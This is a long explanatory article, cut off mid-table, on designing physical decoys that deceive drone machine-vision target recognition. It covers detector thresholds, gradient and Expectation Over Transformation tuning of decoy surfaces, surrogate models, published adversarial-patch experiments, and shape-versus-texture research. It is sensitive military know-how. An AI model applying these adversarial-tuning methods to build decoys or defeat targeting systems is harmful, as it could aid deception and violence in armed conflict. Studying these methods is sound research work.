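# Designing physical decoys to deceive machine-vision target recognition

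## How machine vision picks out targets and what a decoy must do to it

A military decoy is an object that an army sets out for its enemy to mistake for a real target. It may be an inflatable tank, a plywood howitzer or the shape of an aircraft painted on concrete. A successful decoy draws fire away from real equipment and makes the enemy waste a munition. In 1944 a deception unit of the US Army, the 23rd Headquarters Special Troops, set up inflatable tanks in France for German observers to find. Camouflage, by contrast, is a covering or pattern that stops an observer from detecting or recognising a real target.

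Earlier decoys had to deceive a human observer. Russia and Ukraine have been working on drones with machine vision since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Neural networks, which are programs that learn to recognise objects from examples, now do part of target recognition, the task of deciding what kind of military object a sensor is looking at. A decoy may therefore have to deceive a program as well as a person, or instead of one. Some designers have begun to adjust the shape or surface of their decoys for this purpose. Whether these changes work better than an ordinary good copy depends on what the program computes from an image and how much of target selection armies have handed over to it.

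### From a video frame to a list of boxes

The simplest image-recognition program is a classifier, which assigns a whole image to one category. A drone's camera takes in fields, roads and several vehicles at once, so a drone needs an object detector, which draws a box round each object and names its category. The input is a single video frame, a grid of pixels each stored as three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The output is a list of detected objects, each with four numbers for the position and size of its box, a category such as "tank", and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

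Detectors produce that list in different ways. *Exploring Neural Network Methods for Software of Military Object Detection* (Bychkov, Merkulova and colleagues, February 2026) compares three common designs on military objects in drone images. Faster R-CNN works in two stages, with one network proposing rectangles that may contain an object and another classifying what is inside them. YOLO ("You Only Look Once") runs its network once over the whole frame and produces boxes and categories together, which makes it fast. SSD (Single Shot MultiBox Detector) also needs only one pass. It takes boxes for small objects from the network's early layers, where the image grid is still fine, and boxes for large objects from the later, coarser layers.

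To train the network, people first draw a box around each vehicle in thousands of images and record what it is. The network then produces its own boxes for the same images, and a formula called a loss function measures how far off they are. Bychkov and colleagues monitored two losses, one for wrong categories and one for badly placed boxes. The training algorithm repeatedly makes small adjustments to the network's weights to lower the losses.

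The network learns to respond to whatever pixel patterns separated the boxes labelled "tank" from everything else in the training images. Nothing in the training procedure refers to engines, crews or guns, so a decoy works if it reproduces enough of those patterns. Experiments are needed to determine how far the patterns are outlines and how far they are surface texture. The network will also produce scores for an object that is out of distribution, meaning unlike anything it was trained on, because a standard detector has no output for "unfamiliar". It also has no category for "decoy" unless someone has retrained it on labelled pictures of decoys.

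Before filtering, a detector produces hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes per frame, nearly all with low scores. The software merges duplicates and drops every box that scores below a threshold set by the developer or user. If the threshold is 0.5, the software displays a box scoring 0.51 but drops one scoring 0.49. A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance of being right only if someone has checked this on similar images.

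Suppose a detector gives confidence scores of 0.85 to a tank in the open, 0.62 to a wooden copy and 0.55 to a tank half covered by a net. At a threshold of 0.5, it reports all three as tanks. At 0.7, it rejects the wooden copy but also misses the tank under the net. Changing the threshold therefore trades false alarms for missed tanks, and eliminating both requires a better model or camera.

### False alarms and misses

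A detector makes a false alarm when it reports a target where there is none, and a miss when it fails to report a real one. Let *s* be the highest score for any target category among the candidate boxes that cover an object. To cause a miss, camouflage must keep *s* below the threshold on a real vehicle, while a decoy must get *s* above the threshold on a fake one to cause a false alarm.

Fooling a detector with a decoy is easier than hiding from it in one respect and harder in another. Camouflage has to keep the score of every candidate box low in every frame as the drone approaches. A decoy needs only one high-scoring box, in as many frames as the system requires before it acts, and a careful copy of a truck may get a truck's score even if its builder knows nothing about neural networks. However, successful camouflage leaves nothing on the screen to check, while a decoy has to withstand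 inspection because the box drawn around it can prompt a second look from a person or another sensor.

The two errors also affect different statistics. Suppose there are ten real vehicles and ten decoys, and the detector puts boxes on nine of the vehicles and eight of the decoys. Its recall, the share of real targets it found, is 90 per cent. Its precision, the share of its reports that were correct, is nine out of seventeen, or 53 per cent. An army that fired at every box would use almost half its munitions on decoys, despite the detector's high recall.

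Most published research on deceiving detectors studies how to make them miss real objects. In a typical experiment, researchers print a pattern, put it on a person or a car, and measure how far the detection rate falls. The results are useful for camouflage but of little use for decoys, because a pattern that lowers a detector's score for a real car may have no counterpart that raises its score for a plywood one.

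Ordinary performance tests can also fail to penalise false detections. The main criterion in Bychkov and colleagues' comparison was the share of objects present that a detector correctly found. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box, the shared area divided by the combined area, exceeded 0.5. On a sample of 250 images, YOLO found 96 per cent of the objects, Faster R-CNN 95 per cent and SSD 91 per cent. The other criteria were average overlap and time per object, and YOLO was nearly three times as fast as Faster R-CNN. None of these measures gets worse when a detector draws a box round a haystack, so a model could score 96 per cent and still identify every decoy as a target.

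### Designing against a model the enemy keeps secret

How a designer goes about tuning a decoy depends on what he knows of the detector. With white-box knowledge he has the network itself, weights included. He can then calculate, for every point on the decoy's surface, how a small change of colour would change the score, and adjust all the points a little in the direction that raises it. If *p* stands for the surface colours and *s*(*p*) for the resulting "tank" score, each step is

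*p* ← *p* + *η*∇*s*(*p*)

where ∇*s*(*p*) is the gradient, the list of those sensitivities, and *η* is a small step size. A minus sign in place of the plus gives the recipe for camouflage. The mathematics is that of training turned around: training alters the weights and leaves the images alone, while here the weights stay put and the object changes.

A designer with black-box knowledge can only submit images and read the boxes and scores that come back. He can still improve a design by trial and error, but he needs many more attempts. On a battlefield he usually learns even less, because he finds out only that a drone hit his decoy or flew past it, and often cannot tell whether software or a pilot made the choice.

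Because the enemy's detector is unknown, the designer usually tunes the decoy on a surrogate, a detector he can run himself. He then hopes for transfer, which is how well a design tuned on one model deceives another. If a decoy triggers false alarms in 90 of 100 test images on the surrogate and in 35 of 100 on a model the designer never used, the 35 is the better guide to how it will do against the enemy's detector. We can expect some transfer because models trained on similar images and categories come to rely on similar patterns. Differences in architecture, training images or resolution reduce it.

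A plain, faithful copy of a truck should transfer very well across detectors, since a network that recognises real trucks will probably respond to something that looks the same on camera. The fair test of a tuned decoy is therefore to compare it with an untuned copy, on detectors not used in the tuning. A high score on the surrogate alone shows only that the optimisation ran properly.

Many of the detectors deployed in Ukraine probably resemble public models closely enough to help someone choosing a surrogate. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, interviewed Ukrainian officials and manufacturers for *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* and found developers building on open-source vision software and existing models. One product it describes, an add-on module called ZIR, uses a model trained on open-source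 data. But developers also encrypt the onboard software, which makes it hard to extract the weights from a captured drone, and they favour small models trained on small datasets because they can retrain those quickly. A decoy surface tuned against one model may therefore face a different one a few months later.

Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russian autonomous guidance systems run on hardware such as the Raspberry Pi 4, a hobbyist single-board computer, or a Chinese equivalent costing about $100. Such modest hardware limits the size of the network it can run at video speed, which helps narrow down which network a drone might be using.

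### Searching and tracking

CSIS describes automatic target recognition as software detecting something of interest, classifying it and then tracking it from frame to frame. In many drone systems, a person finds and identifies the target, and the software only tracks it.

A basic tracker starts with a small patch of the image that the operator has marked. In each new frame, it searches nearby for the region that best matches the patch, and the autopilot steers to keep that region centred. The tracker doesn't classify objects, so it will follow whatever was marked, whether a real truck or a dummy. The Institute for the Study of War uses "machine vision" in roughly this sense, for algorithms that let a drone store the image of a target and lock on to it even when it moves.

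NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a demonstration in a field outside Kyiv. A pilot for The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, steered a small drone towards an old car that a colleague was driving along a dirt road. He selected the car, and a red flash on his monitor confirmed the lock. He then let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. This model's onboard computer controls the last 500 metres of a flight.

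A decoy can deceive a system like that only if it first deceives the pilot. Once the pilot has chosen a target, a surface tuned to raise a "tank" score has very little effect. Trackers can also fail without a decoy. The Institute for the Study of War mentions footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3, a Russian attack drone, locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. A tracker whose stored patch slid from the vehicle to its surroundings would behave this way, though one video cannot establish the cause, and nothing suggests that anyone had placed the debris there as a decoy.

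A searching detector scans every frame without anyone marking a target first, so a decoy can trigger a false alarm before a person is involved. A person may still review the detection afterwards. In October 2026, *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a Radio Svoboda report by Kuzakov and Martyshchenko, quoted a speaker who said that the AI can pick out a target a kilometre away that the operator may not even see, and put a square on it. The operator then judges a spot that the machine has already marked. Automatic detection and human target selection can also be combined in one aircraft. The Fourth Law's drone carries a neural network trained on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects, although the company insists that humans select the target.

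### Pixels on target

How much any observer can make of an object, human or machine, depends on how many pixels it covers. A camera *W* pixels wide with a field of view of angle *θ* takes in, at distance *d*, a strip of ground 2*d* tan(*θ*/2) wide. An object of length *L* seen from the side therefore covers

*n* = *WL* / (2*d* tan(*θ*/2))

pixels. Take a camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 40-degree field of view and a truck 7 metres long. At 1 km the strip is 728 metres wide, each metre gets 2.6 pixels, and the truck is about 18 pixels long. At 300 metres it is about 62 pixels long.

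At 1 km, the truck is only 18 pixels long and perhaps eight high, and a wheel is two or three across. Each pixel covers 38 centimetres, so any painted pattern with smaller patches blurs into an average colour. At 300 metres a pixel covers 11 centimetres, and much more of the pattern remains visible. Small position errors also matter more when scoring a detector at the longer range. A predicted box of the right size that sits three pixels too far left and two too high overlaps the true one by only 45 per cent, which fails the usual test. Many detectors also shrink the frame before they process it, commonly to a width of 640 pixels. That would leave the truck at 1 km six pixels long, unless the developer cuts the frame into tiles, which takes more computing time.

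This arithmetic may help explain why sources disagree about range. CSIS reports that recognition ranges in Ukraine have grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in optimal conditions. But according to the Institute for the Study of War, a Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing machine-vision drones for almost two years said in May 2025 that the cameras on FPV (first-person-view) drones cannot recognise targets at 500 metres. Pilots steer these drones by live video from the nose. Both sources may be right about their own equipment. The table compares the length of the same truck in pixels for the camera above and an imagined cheap one, 720 pixels wide with a 120-degree view, ignoring lens distortion.

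| Distance | 1,920 pixels, 40° | 720 pixels, 120° |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 62 | 5 |
| 500 m | 37 | 3 |
| 1 km | 18 | 1.5 |
| 2 km | 9 | under 1 |

With the wide lens, the truck must be within about 80 metres to cover 18 pixels. Recognition at 2 km suggests a narrower lens than the one in the example. With a field of view of about 21 degrees, the truck would cover 18 pixels at that distance.

CSIS's ranges come from a study based on interviews with officials and with companies that have products to sell. A range is of little use to a decoy builder without the false-alarm rate that goes with it. CSIS also says the software counters decoys, but lists decoys among the software's most pressing problems.

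### How much drones in Ukraine choose for themselves

Sources from 2025 and 2026 disagree about how far drones now select their own targets, partly because they describe different steps in the process and partly because practice has changed quickly.

According to CSIS, Ukraine began purchasing 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, compared with nearly two million drones of all kinds built that year, and people still made the decisions to attack. The Institute for the Study of War judged in June 2025 that neither side was using such drones at scale. It also cited a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert's report of a Russian drone that detected, classified and selected targets and didn't need an operator to approve the strike. The expert said the drone was flying in test groups of two to six.

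Since then, the use of machine vision has expanded greatly in terminal guidance, which steers a drone over the last stretch of its flight. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates its wide use on Ukrainian FPV drones to 2025 and on fixed-wing drones that attack supply routes to 2026. It is attractive because the drone can still hit its target when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), summarising a *New York Times* report in January, said both armies were fielding drones that sometimes complete the final seconds of an attack on their own. In September, InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінює сучасну війну та прискорює роботу дронів* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* account of drones that recognise dozens of categories of military object within parameters an operator sets before launch. Ukraine says its AI-assisted strikes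 rose tenfold in 2026, but that figure could include strikes in which the pilot chose the target and software only tracked it, so it does not show how often software found the target.

People still choose the targets, according to Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine*, which stated categorically in July 2026 that every drone needs at least one human operator. It reported that only elements of machine vision are in use, and that cheap attack drones usually cannot hunt for targets because their cameras are too crude and their flights too short. The Fourth Law told NPR much the same about its own product at the end of October.

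There are exceptions, but it is hard to tell how common they are. In June 2026 the drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi told *New Scientist* about a trial of drones that found and struck targets by themselves after launch. Shpodareva (2026), in *Без оператора і без зв'язку*, dates the trial to about two years earlier and writes that it may have killed people. Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyi as calling it a test that never went into wider use.

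The newest claims concern Russian long-range drones. Kryzhanivska reports that drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target without an operator. A Ukrainian summary of a *Financial Times* article, *Росія дедалі частіше б'є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026), quotes Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president on military technology. He said that under jamming the standard program keeps such a drone searching for a target until it runs out of fuel, while another version strikes anywhere. This is a Ukrainian account of Russian weapons, and it does not specify which categories the detector looks for or what detection threshold it uses. If Beskrestnov is right about the search mode, a false detection by the software would be enough to determine where the drone comes down, and a decoy would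 not also have to deceive a pilot.

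## The printed turtle taken for a rifle and the stop sign that was not there

Researchers have been making physical objects that cause neural networks to detect things that are not there since at least 2017. That year, one team used a 3D printer to make a toy turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle. A year later, another team stuck printed patches on a cupboard, and an object detector labelled them as stop signs. Neither experiment involved a military target, and both used networks that are now old. The turtle result is still relevant because a Ukrainian proposal would apply it to decoys.

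### A pattern that works from every side

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a neural network give a wrong answer. The early ones were image files. A program changed the pixels by amounts too small to notice, and the classifier's answer changed. A slight rotation or a change of light often restored the right answer, so the method was nearly useless for a solid object, which a camera may see from any side.

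Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by putting the changes of view into the optimisation itself. The gradient step described earlier, *p* ← *p* + *η*∇*s*(*p*), raises the score for one picture. Their method, Expectation Over Transformation (EOT), raises an average over many simulated pictures of the same object. It looks for the surface pattern *x*′ that maximises

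E[ log *P*(*c* | *t*(*x*′)) − *λ* ‖LAB(*t*(*x*′)) − LAB(*t*(*x*))‖ ], with *t* drawn from *T*

Here *x* is the object's original surface pattern, *x*′ is the altered one, and *c* is the wrong category the designer wants, such as "rifle". *T* is a range of viewing conditions, *t* is one set drawn at random from it, and *t*(*x*′) is the picture of the altered object under those conditions. *P* is the probability the classifier assigns to *c* for that picture, and E is the average over all draws. The second term penalizes visible change. It measures the difference between the altered and original objects in LAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people perceive, and *λ* sets how heavily that difference counts.

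EOT averages the logarithm of the probability, so a pattern that fails from one side scores poorly even if it does very well from others. Suppose one pattern gives "rifle" a probability of 0.9 from the left and 0.01 from the right, while another gives it 0.4 from both sides. The first has the higher average probability, 0.455 against 0.4, but its average logarithm is about −2.4, against −0.9 for the second, so EOT prefers the second.

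At each step, the program simulates 40 views, calculates how a small change in each surface colour would affect the result in each view, and adjusts the pattern by the average. In any one view, each pixel is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the calculation stays simple even for a complicated shape. When designing objects to print, Athalye and colleagues let the simulated object turn to any angle and the brightness vary from half to double. They also added camera noise and random colour errors, because their 3D printer reproduced colours badly.

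The classifier was InceptionV3, a public network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. The team had its weights and could compute its gradients, so *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists EOT as a white-box method. In simulation, the team tested ten objects with 20 randomly chosen target categories each. The classifier gave the target category in 83.4 per cent of views on average, though some pairs of object and target did far worse.

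They then printed two of the objects, a turtle meant to be classified as a rifle and a baseball meant to be classified as espresso, and took 100 photographs of each while walking round it. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16 and labelled it a turtle in two. It labelled the baseball espresso in 59, gave it another wrong label in 31 and labelled it a baseball in ten. It classified prints without the altered pattern correctly every time, so the errors came from the pattern rather than the printing.

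Many of the turtle's other wrong labels were related to the target label, "rifle". The most common were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle". A decoy designer could tolerate such errors, since a dummy tank that software classifies as a self-propelled gun may still draw fire.

### From a classifier to a detector

The turtle result is limited because InceptionV3 assigns every image to one of its categories and has no category for "nothing here". The turtle was already the main object in the picture, so the pattern only had to change which category ranked highest, whereas a decoy must first get a detector to report an object at all.

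*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reports that altered signs that had fooled a classifier did not fool two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. The classifier had received an image already cropped to the sign. A detector has to locate the sign and draw a box around it, and the box's position varies slightly each time, so the pattern must work despite those shifts as well as changes in distance, angle and light.

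Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, overcame this problem by moving and rotating the pattern at random during the optimisation. They worked with YOLO v2, which divides each frame into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes per cell, 1,805 in all. It gives each box a confidence that the box contains an object and a probability for each of 80 categories. The software multiplies the confidence by a category's probability to get the score it compares with the threshold.

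In the creation attack, the program placed a patch at random positions in a scene. It first raised the confidence that a box contained an object to 0.2, then raised the probability that the object was a stop sign. A box that just met both goals, with a confidence of 0.2 and a stop-sign probability of 0.5, would score 0.1, the detection threshold in these experiments. That threshold was lenient, since the paper gives YOLO v2's default as 0.25, at which the software would drop such a box.

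The team printed the patch, stuck several copies on an office wall and a cupboard, and filmed them from within 10 feet (about 3 metres). Across several videos, YOLO v2 falsely detected stop signs in 25 to 79 per cent of the frames. The rate depended heavily on the sticker's size, its surroundings and the camera's movement. Eykholt and colleagues called the result preliminary because they had spent much less time and simulated fewer conditions for this attack than for the paper's main experiment.

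That main experiment was a disappearance attack, which is meant to make the detector miss an object. The team covered a real stop sign with a full-size printed poster or with two printed strips. The program lowered the highest stop-sign probability among all the boxes, since a single high-scoring box would be enough for the detector to report the sign. The team began filming 30 feet from the sign, three times as far as in the creation attack, and also ran the videos through Faster R-CNN to measure how well the attack transferred. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector reported no stop sign.

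| | YOLO v2, indoors | YOLO v2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Two strips | 85.0% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

Eykholt and colleagues reported no outdoor trial and no transfer test for the creation stickers. Because the effort was so unequal, the lower rates don't show that false alarms are inherently harder to cause than misses. The missing creation figures also can't be inferred from the disappearance figures or from those for patterns that hide vehicles.

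### What carries over to a decoy

Distance is the most obvious obstacle. Athalye and colleagues let their simulated camera move only between 2.5 and 3.0 units from the object, a factor of 1.2. A target's apparent size grows sixfold as a drone closes from 300 metres to 50. EOT can cover a wider range, but the researchers warn that this generally requires a more visible change to the surface, and that the method offers no guarantee outside the range the designer chose.

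A later experiment on false stop signs partly solved this. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) made a poster 60 centimetres square with one pattern inside another. The detector responds to the whole poster from far away and to the centre alone from nearby. On a cloudy day, the poster made YOLO v3 detect a false stop sign in over 98 per cent of frames at 5 to 10 metres, and from straight ahead the rate stayed above 80 per cent out to 25 metres. On a sunny day the rate fell quickly beyond 15 metres, which the team attributed to reflections. With the camera in a car moving at 30 km/h, the poster worked in 76 per cent of frames on a straight road and 78 per cent at a crossroads.

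These distances are short for a battlefield, but a 60-centimetre poster at 25 metres is as many pixels wide as a 7-metre truck at about 290 metres on the same camera. If a designer could enlarge the pattern to cover the whole side of a dummy truck, Zhao and colleagues' results would therefore correspond to ranges at which some drones do recognise targets. The creation stickers worked only at closer range, and even one as large as the poster, filmed from 3 metres, would correspond to a truck only 36 metres away. A truck 1 km away looks as small as the poster would at 86 metres, more than three times the greatest distance in the tests.

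Distance also weakens this kind of decoy. Zhao and colleagues found that the false sign worked best close up and that hiding a real one worked best far away, because distance removes the detail the detector depends on. Eykholt and colleagues saw the same loss in their videos. In poor light, at long range or at a sharp angle, only the sign's shape, general colour and lettering remained visible, and the fine pattern stopped working. They suggested that an attack under such conditions would have to change the sign's outline, for example with attachments round its edge. A searching drone that chooses its target from a kilometre away may do so before a tuned surface has any influence.

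A decoy's designer may not know which model it has to fool. Zhao and colleagues tuned their poster on YOLO v3, then ran the videos of it through four other detectors at a threshold of 0.5. Outdoors, Mask R-CNN detected a false stop sign in 56 per cent of frames, Faster R-CNN in 48, R-FCN in 47 and SSD in 8, so the poster transferred fairly well to three of the four. Indoors, the same poster fooled Mask R-CNN in only 2 per cent of frames and R-FCN in 20. The two sets of videos may have differed in other ways, but the team had separate evidence that detectors respond to an object's surroundings. A stop sign was easier to hide indoors, where stop signs do not belong, or when it had no pole. A dummy tank may likewise work better in settings where the training images usually showed tanks.

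A decoy designer is less free to choose the category than Athalye and colleagues were. They could pick "rifle" at random because InceptionV3 has a category for rifles. A decoy designer has to guess which categories the enemy's detector has. If it groups all vehicles together, the extra work of making a dummy look like a particular type of tank does not help deceive the software.

The larger difference is how the object should look to a person. A plain picture of a stop sign would very probably have triggered YOLO v2 too, and more reliably than the stickers did. The stickers were interesting because people would not see a stop sign in them. An army usually wants a dummy that both a pilot and a program take for a tank. A printed panel that only software reports as a tank could still be useful against a drone with no human in the loop, and it might be cheap and easy to carry. But if someone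 looks at the video, the panel is less useful than a painted plywood copy.

A designer could also use EOT on a more conventional decoy, starting from a good copy of the target. If *x* is realistic tank paint instead of a turtle's shell and *c* is "tank", the penalty term will keep the surface close to the paint while the program raises the score. This starting point is much easier than a turtle, since the copy probably gets a fair tank score already. The success rates for the turtle and the stickers don't show how much the tuning would add, because neither had to beat a faithful imitation of the thing it was meant to be taken for.

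### False alarms in newer experiments

Work from 2025 suggests that patches can still cause false alarms, but not reliably. In *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, Na, Lee and colleagues (2025) imitated an unstaffed shop with a shelf and a camera, and tested printed patches on a YOLOv5 detector they had trained to recognise snacks and fruit. Patches meant to make the detector report a product that was not there succeeded in 24.0 per cent of frames for snacks and 44.6 per cent for fruit. Patches meant to hide a real product succeeded in 69.1 and 77.6 per cent. Because the same team tested both kinds in the same trial, this gap is better evidence than the one in the stop-sign paper that it is harder to cause a false alarm with a patch than to hide an object.

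Results varied widely around the averages, from target products that never appeared to others that appeared in most frames. In digital tests, the same few products were vulnerable on both YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. A decoy designer would therefore have to find out whether "tank" or "howitzer" is one of the easy categories before developing a pattern. When a patch lay on the background, away from any real product, the detector also drew a box no larger than the patch. Software can use a drone's height to estimate how large a tank should appear and reject a box that is far too small, so a small panel is unlikely to pass for a vehicle.

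The patches mostly failed when transferred to another detector. Na and colleagues tuned them on Faster R-CNN and tested them on YOLOv5, in digital images only. The false products appeared about 1 per cent of the time, and even the three easiest reached no more than 4.4 per cent. The rates rose to about 11 per cent for snacks and 21 per cent for fruit when the team tuned the patches on a substitute model trained on the target detector's outputs. But this requires submitting many images to the enemy's detector and reading the boxes it returns, which an army could do only with a captured drone whose software it could run. The substitute was also a larger version of YOLOv5, so the two models had much in common.

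The team also noticed that their patches drifted towards the colours and shapes of the product they were meant to imitate. Rewarding a colour match raised the success rate of false fruit from 44 to 48 per cent at best. To some extent, then, the optimisation was producing a crude copy of the target, which is what an ordinary decoy builder starts with.

A solid object has also caused a system to detect a vehicle that wasn't there. *SABER* (2025) describes a patterned cylinder placed beside a real car, in view of a driving system that combines camera images into a map seen from above. The system detected two cars instead of one. It worked normally with a plain grey cylinder in the same spot, so the pattern caused the error. This was a proof of concept, and because the scene included a real car, it does not show that the cylinder would have been detected as a car in an empty field.

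A pattern that works on screen can still fail when printed. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), a patch designed to hide a cup from Faster R-CNN worked digitally, but with the printed sticker the detector's confidence stayed at 1.0. The researchers then optimised the patch in front of the camera, and the detector stopped reporting the cup. This patch hid a real object, whereas a decoy has to trigger a false detection, but a tuned decoy would lose effectiveness in the same way when reproduced in paint or fabric and exposed to weather.

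These results don't show how a current detector would respond. YOLOv5 dates from 2020, so even the shop experiment tested an older design. Older designs may matter more on drones than elsewhere because small networks suit cheap onboard computers, but this is a guess about what the drones carry. The closest thing to a test on recent commercial products is Wang, Xie and colleagues' *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which tested three published methods of hiding road signs against four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. The original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6 per cent. On the cars, two of the 30 combinations worked, both against stop-sign recognition in the same car model.

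Wang and colleagues ran those road tests only with hiding attacks. In three of the four cars, they also found that a sign shown for one second stayed in the system's memory for at least a minute, until the car had driven past the spot. This favours false alarms, because a false sign needs to work only once, while a pattern that hides a sign must work at every moment when the car might detect it.

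The same reasoning applies to a drone, and the rule its software uses can matter more than the success rate per frame. If a decoy triggers a false alarm in a fraction *p* of frames, and five frames are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. When *p* is 0.25, the low end of the creation attack, a decoy that needs only one detection succeeds 76 per cent of the time. If the software requires three detections out of five, it succeeds 10 per cent of the time. At the high end, where *p* is 0.79, the decoy still succeeds 93 per cent of the time under the stricter rule. Successive video frames resemble each other, so in practice false alarms would come in runs and the exact numbers would differ.

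Experiments from 2026 also used images that need no tuning. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes an attack in which a projector casts false lane markings or obstacles into the camera's view. The paper distinguishes this from adversarial patterns because a projected obstacle also looks plausible to people and the network responds as it was trained to. *Ghost Attack* (2026) uses 19th-century optical illusions against face recognition, without access to the model or a pattern computed for it. It cites earlier work in which Nassi and colleagues projected pedestrians and road signs that driver-assistance systems detected as real.

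A dummy tank that simply looks like a tank is more like the projected pedestrian than the turtle. Retraining a detector to reject the dummy is also harder, because the detector must still report the real tanks the dummy resembles.

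## Experiments on whether neural networks use outline or surface texture

How closely a dummy tank must resemble a real one depends on which parts of its appearance the network uses. If trained detectors rely mainly on a coarse outline, a builder can cut the right shape out of plywood and skip the fine detail. If they rely on texture, that shape may fail, and the money is better spent on paint. Researchers have argued over this for about a decade, mostly by testing classifiers on pictures of animals and household objects. They disagree partly because their experiments measure different things.

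### A cat with elephant skin

An ordinary photograph of a cat shows both its outline and its fur, so a correct answer doesn't show which the network used. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two with cue-conflict images. They gave a cat the skin of an elephant using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the fine patterns of another while keeping the larger contours. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, labelled the result "Indian elephant" with a probability of 64 per cent, followed by a kind of lemur and a black swan.

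The team made 1,280 such images from 160 pictures of objects and 48 textures, in 16 categories that included cars, trucks and aeroplanes. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then picked a category. Four convolutional neural networks (CNNs) classified the same images. CNNs slide small filters over a picture and combine the results layer by layer. All four were trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs.

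The score counts only the answers that match one of the two cues. If *n*ₛ answers match the shape and *n*ₜ match the texture, the shape share is *n*ₛ / (*n*ₛ + *n*ₜ). It was 95.9 per cent for people, 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 31.2 per cent for GoogLeNet, 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50 and 17.2 per cent for VGG-16. On these figures, the claim that networks rely on coarse outlines looks plainly wrong, at least for classifiers of that generation.

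The shape share leaves out answers that matched neither cue. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) report that their own ResNet-50 gave the shape's category for 11.7 per cent of the images and the texture's for 48.4 per cent, so about 40 per cent of its answers matched neither. The shape share works out at 19.5 per cent, but the 11.7 per cent matters more for a decoy, which draws no fire if the software labels its shape as something else. That figure also comes from images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, which most decoys don't do. A plywood tank has a surface unlike a real tank's, but it rarely has the surface of something else the detector is looking for.

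### Silhouettes and their pieces

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested outlines without any conflicting texture. They showed VGG-19, another CNN trained on ImageNet, 40 black silhouettes on a white background and counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the network's five most probable out of 1,000. VGG-19 was correct on 20 of the 40, with 13 of the 20 man-made objects and seven of the 20 animals. The higher score for man-made objects is slightly encouraging for the design of vehicle decoys.

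Colour mattered even though the silhouettes had no surface detail. The network got seven right when the figures were white on black, and nine when they were red on white. It recognised a black cannon, but when the cannon was red, its top five answers included "fire engine". Baker and colleagues suggest that black figures resemble backlit objects, which would have appeared in the network's training photographs.

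When shown 40 objects drawn as a thin black line round a white interior, VGG-19 included the correct label in its top five guesses for only two. When the team traced the outlines of the silhouettes from the earlier test, the network did so for three. It had recognised about half of the filled silhouettes, and people easily recognised both the silhouettes and the outlines.

The most informative test used six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised, including a warplane, a hammer and a violin. The researchers first cut up the figures and rearranged the parts, which destroyed the overall shape but kept most of the local curves. The network still ranked the right category in its top five for five of the six, while people given one second identified 23 per cent. The researchers then reassembled the figures and gave them saw-toothed edges. People identified 92 per cent of these, while the network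 got none right.

VGG-19 apparently responded to short stretches of contour, such as a wing tip or the claw of a hammer, and how they fitted together made little difference. Wrong proportions would therefore matter little in a decoy, while ragged plywood edges or netting draped over the contour could make it much less effective. But six pictures of large, clear objects, tested on one old network, are weak evidence for a rule about building decoys.

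### Objections to the cat test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the cue-conflict images favoured texture. Style transfer had covered the background as well as the object, so elephant skin filled far more of the picture than the cat's contour did. The textures also carried colour and fragments of contour. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) had already reported that ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly as a whitened background was gradually restored.

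Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of putting two in conflict. To break up shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the squares. A 3 by 3 grid destroys the overall arrangement, and a 6 by 6 grid also cuts through the parts. To weaken texture, they applied a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the altered pictures. The table gives each one's accuracy as a percentage of its accuracy on the unaltered pictures.

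| | Shuffled 3 by 3 | Shuffled 6 by 6 | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
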